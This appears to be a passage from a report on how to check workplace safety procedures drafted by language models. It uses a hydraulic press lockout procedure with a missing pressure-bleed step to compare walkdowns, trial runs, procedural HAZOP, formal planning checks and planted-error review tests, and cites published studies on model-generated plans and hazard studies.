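The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio once lost the water supply that normally carries heat away from the reactor. Its procedures called for operators to switch at certain instrument readings to "feed and bleed" cooling, in which they pump in fresh water and let hot coolant escape. The operators did not switch immediately. According to the NRC, they couldn't clearly identify those readings on the instruments they had, and the plant's programme for improving its procedures had missed the problem. Someone comparing the procedure with the instruments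 beforehand could have found it. The operators were also hoping to restore the normal water supply, so clearer instruments alone might not have made them act sooner.

A walkdown that only follows the text is much less useful for finding omissions. The press's control panel, disconnect and start button are all where the draft places them, so the draft passes. To find missing steps, the people doing the walkdown also have to follow each pipe, cable and linkage on the machine and ask what could still move, spray or fall with the power off. Someone who doesn't recognise the accumulator can still ask why its gauge isn't at zero, unless the pressure has leaked away over the weekend.

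This takes two people about an hour for a machine of this size. They may still miss a second accumulator behind a panel, a setting hidden in the control software, or a fault that appears only when the plant runs abnormally.

### Trying the procedure out

In a trial run, intended users who did not write the procedure follow it exactly as written while an observer notes every hesitation, question and improvised action. Experienced fitters make poor testers because they fill gaps out of habit. A newcomer is more likely to expose a vague instruction, a missing value or a step that takes too long.

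Organisations can choose how realistic to make the trial. Ostrom and colleagues mainly used simulator exercises and walk-throughs at the Idaho reactor, but they also held some table-top sessions, where operators talked through a procedure in a meeting. The operators' comments led to changes in the procedures' layout, and taking part also served as training. User testing of NHS medicine pages with nurses showed that trials can improve safety-critical text considerably.

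But testing a procedure that has a dangerous gap can hurt the tester. If the accumulator is flat during the shop's trial, the tester is safe but the trial won't reveal the gap. If it is charged, the tester could be injured or killed. The walkdown therefore has to come first. In the trial, the tester should stop with the spanner beside the hose fitting while a fitter who knows the press reads every gauge. A simulator removes the danger, but it reproduces only the hazards its builders knew about.

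### Asking what happens when a step goes wrong

A procedural HAZOP applies a fixed set of guide words to every step. The team usually includes someone who does the job, someone who understands the equipment and a leader who keeps the discussion moving. Lists of guide words vary, but the table takes six common ideas from them and applies each to one step of the press draft, "Open the main electrical disconnect".

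| Guide word | Question for the team | What the team might realise |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | What if the fitter leaves it closed? | The start-button test would show that the press has power |
| Partly done | What if it removes only part of the energy? | Oil pressure and a raised ram could remain |
| Too early | What if the fitter opens it before lowering the ram? | The ram stays up and needs a prop |
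| Too late | What if the fitter has already started on the hose? | The pump could start and spray oil |
| Wrong action | What if the fitter opens another machine's disconnect? | The start-button test would expose this too |
| Extra action | What if the fitter also switches off something else? | Another machine might lose its cooling or lighting |

The method is weak at finding omissions. The team applies the guide words only to steps in the draft, so if the draft leaves out the bleed step, nobody asks what happens if the fitter skips it. Some teams add the guide word "missing" and ask, before each step, whether something else should already have happened. In the table, the questions about partial isolation and timing lead the team towards stored energy even without that word, but somebody still has to know about the accumulator or bring an up-to-date hydraulic diagram.

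The study is also slow. A team of four that spends two and a half minutes on each question needs three hours to apply six guide words to a 12-step procedure, or 12 hours of staff time. That is hard to justify for an office task but easy to justify for restarting a chemical reactor. The time required may tempt firms to keep postponing the study, as Esso did at Longford.

The emergency procedures that Ostrom and colleagues describe have two columns. The left column gives the instruction, and the right column tells the operator what to do if it doesn't work. Beside "check that the gauge reads zero", an author would have to write something like "if it doesn't, stop and call the supervisor". Leaving that out would create an empty cell, which is easy to see, unlike a missing step.

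### Checking order and conditions with software

Bashatah (2024), in *A Method for Formal Analysis and Simulation of Standard Operating Procedures*, points out that authorities certify machines and license their operators but regulate procedures only loosely, and that time and cost limit how much procedures are tested. Software can do some of the testing if someone first turns the procedure into a formal model, which specifies the conditions that must hold before each step and the effects that hold after it.

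Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs*, used GPT-4 to convert recipes, business processes and sets of software commands into structured plans. A planner, a program that searches for a workable sequence of actions, then checked whether someone could get from start to finish with everything each step needed. The plans scored 100% on this check in all three collections. They scored between 92.5% and 95.7% for completeness, but GPT-4 itself judged this by comparing the plans with the original text. A faithful conversion would also omit any step missing from the original procedure.

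Their method would probably also pass the press draft, because when a step needs something that no earlier step provides, the method treats it as available from the start. If the step "loosen the hose" requires zero oil pressure, the software would treat the pressure as already zero.

The metalworking shop could fix this by entering the real starting state, with the accumulator charged and the ram raised. The planner would then find no way to reach "loosen the hose", because no step in the draft releases the pressure. That would prove there is a gap, which none of the other checks can do. But whoever enters the starting state has to know about the accumulator, and the proof holds only if the conditions are right.

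Simulation can also estimate whether people will finish in time. *Comparative Analysis of Standard Operating Procedures Across Safety-Critical Domains* reports 10,000 computer runs of each simulated procedure, with a random time drawn for each step. The predicted failure rates for the car procedures ranged from 2.7% to 63.5%. The step times came from general data on human performance, so the ranking of the procedures is more believable than the percentages. This kind of simulation can't show whether a procedure contains the right steps.

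### The press draft under every check

The table shows whether each check would catch the two missing actions. The staff times are rough guesses for a procedure of about 12 steps.

| Check | Staff time | Exposes the missing ram prop? | Exposes the missing bleed step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | ½ hour | No | No |
| Tracing requirements | 3 hours | Yes, if the manual calls for a prop | Only if the accumulator is on record |
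| Listing hazards first | 1 hour | If the reviewer thinks of gravity | If the reviewer asks about oil pressure and gets a full answer |
| Walkdown that follows the draft | 2 hours | No | No |
| Walkdown that looks for stored energy | 2 hours | Yes | Yes, if the accumulator is charged or someone recognises it |
| Trial run | 6 hours | If the ram is up and the observer knows the danger | If the accumulator is charged and the observer reads its gauge |
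| Procedural HAZOP | 12 hours | Probably | If someone knows the press or has a current diagram |
| Formal check | 4 hours | If someone enters the raised ram | If someone enters the charged accumulator |

The two kinds of walkdown take the same time, so the important difference is what the shop asks people to look for. Walkdown findings also improve checks that take less work, such as desk review. Once somebody has seen the accumulator and added it to the machine's records, a desk reviewer can check whether this procedure and every later revision include a step for it.

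### Giving the model fewer decisions

Taking decisions away from the model can also prevent some errors. D'Souza and colleagues do this with the order of steps in assembly manuals. Ordinary software sorts the parts using recorded rules about which must be attached first. If the rules allow more than one next part, the software flags the choice for a person to check, and if the rules contradict each other, it records an inconsistency. The language model only writes the sentence for each step, and nobody can export the manual until a reviewer has resolved every required flag.

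In the test assembly, the parts appeared in the recorded order, and the instruction for the bolts had the right number and torque. The test used a built-in example, so it is weak evidence of how the system handles a real design file. A separate rule added an electrical warning to any part with "motor" in its name, including the motor bracket, which is just a piece of metal. One false warning does little harm, but workers who saw many would learn to skip the real ones.

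A second design limits the form of what the model writes. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) applied this design to rules that predict when a self-driving car will stay in its lane. An existing rule was wrong in 27 of 198 simulated runs. They gave eight model variants the rule, evidence from the runs and a strict grammar of permitted symbols, and asked each for a corrected rule. All eight corrected rules matched all 198 runs.

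This result is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the researchers had used the same set of runs to guide the corrections. Experts then checked whether each condition in the new rules had any basis in the car's stated operating conditions. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 1.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2, meaning that 80% of its conditions were invalid, although the experts had given its explanation full marks. Some models also added limits that looked cautious but had no support, such as changing "above 0" to "between 0 and 8". Gaaloul and colleagues conclude that a grammar alone does not guarantee safety. A lockout template with a compulsory "stored energy" field would have the same limitation, since a model could fill the field with a well-formed but wrong entry.

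Models can also draft the hazard study. Liang and Sin, in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report a system that produces about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes, with causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations. Few industrial studies were available to serve as a reference, so they relied on experts' opinions to compare models and workflows. The share of real hazards the system misses is therefore unknown.

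One engineer would need ten hours to read 200 rows at three minutes each, and would still find it hard to notice a missing row. It would probably be better for the team to do its own study first and then search the model's rows for anything the team had overlooked.

### Measuring a review with planted errors

A firm can test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they find. The experiment with doctors and AI-drafted messages used this method. There seem to be no published results for workplace procedures, but the method is simple enough for a firm to use itself.

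Suppose someone outside the review team takes 40 sound procedures and removes one safety-critical step from each of 20. A reviewer could find ten of the gaps by reading the manual, and the other ten only by examining the machine. The tester mixes all 40 procedures into the reviewers' ordinary work over several months, because a sudden batch of test documents would make the reviewers more careful than usual.

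| Where the evidence is | Gaps planted | Gaps found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the manual | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Only at the machine | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The most useful result is that the reviewers read manuals well but seldom leave their desks, which the total of 60% doesn't show. If reviewers also report missing steps in most of the 20 untouched procedures, they are probably objecting whether or not a step is missing.

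The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of what gets through:

real gaps in the drafts ≈ real gaps found ÷ detection rate

If the same reviewers found 30 real gaps in a year's drafts, the drafts contained about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50, and the reviewers missed about 20. With only 20 planted gaps, though, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, so they could have missed anywhere from 7 to 53. The firm might then require walkdowns and repeat the test with fresh gaps. A rise from three in ten to eight in ten at the machine would be encouraging, but chance could still just about explain a difference that large.

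The estimate also assumes that real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones. Real gaps are probably harder to find, because some involve hazards that nobody at the firm knows about, and the firm can't plant gaps of that kind.

The tester must record every planted gap in a register and ensure that no altered procedure can reach the shop floor, since a forgotten one would be a signed procedure with a real dangerous gap. Managers should use the results to change the review, not to punish reviewers, who might otherwise report every doubt to protect themselves. Knowing that some drafts contain planted gaps may also make reviewers more careful.

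### Matching the checks to the harm

Few firms could run all of these checks on every document. A reasonable approach is to identify the worst harm a gap could cause and use more checks when that harm is more severe. The times again assume a procedure of about 12 steps.

| Worst likely result of a gap | Example | Checks | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted time or material | Monthly stock count | A read-through by someone who does the job | ½ hour |
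| Minor injury or damage | Moving stock with a hand pallet truck | Add a hazard list and tracing | 4½ hours |
| Death or serious injury | Replacing a hose on the press | Add a walkdown that looks for stored energy, then a trial run | 12½ hours |
| Several deaths or loss of a plant | Restarting a chemical reactor | Add a procedural HAZOP, and a simulator trial if possible | 24½ hours or more |

The firm should assign the level by the type of work, not by what the draft contains. Anyone who graded the press procedure from its draft, which lists only electrical energy, would have chosen too few checks. A rule that puts every lockout procedure in the third row avoids this. It also makes sense to move a procedure up a row if contractors or new staff will use it, or if it covers an emergency so rare that no early user will discover the fault.

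Checking can use up the time that the model saved. At the Cargill plant, AI saved two days, or about 16 hours, on each policy. If procedures save the same amount, the third row would use 12½ of those hours, and the fourth would use more than all 16.

The balance between checking time and time saved is better across a whole company. Suppose it drafts 100 procedures, with 60 in the first row, 25 in the second, 12 in the third and three in the fourth. The checks take about 366 hours, compared with 1,600 hours saved. Procedures that people write need checking too, so not all of that time should be attributed to using the model. NRC listed too few resources for developing and maintaining procedures among the common weaknesses at the nuclear plants, which had no language models.

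The objection is much stronger for a firm like the metalworking shop, where most procedures may belong in the third row. A fitter who writes a procedure at the press does much of the walkdown while writing, but a coordinator with a model's draft has to arrange one separately. The shop would gain only three or four hours per document by using the model, so it might reasonably ask the fitter to write the procedure instead.
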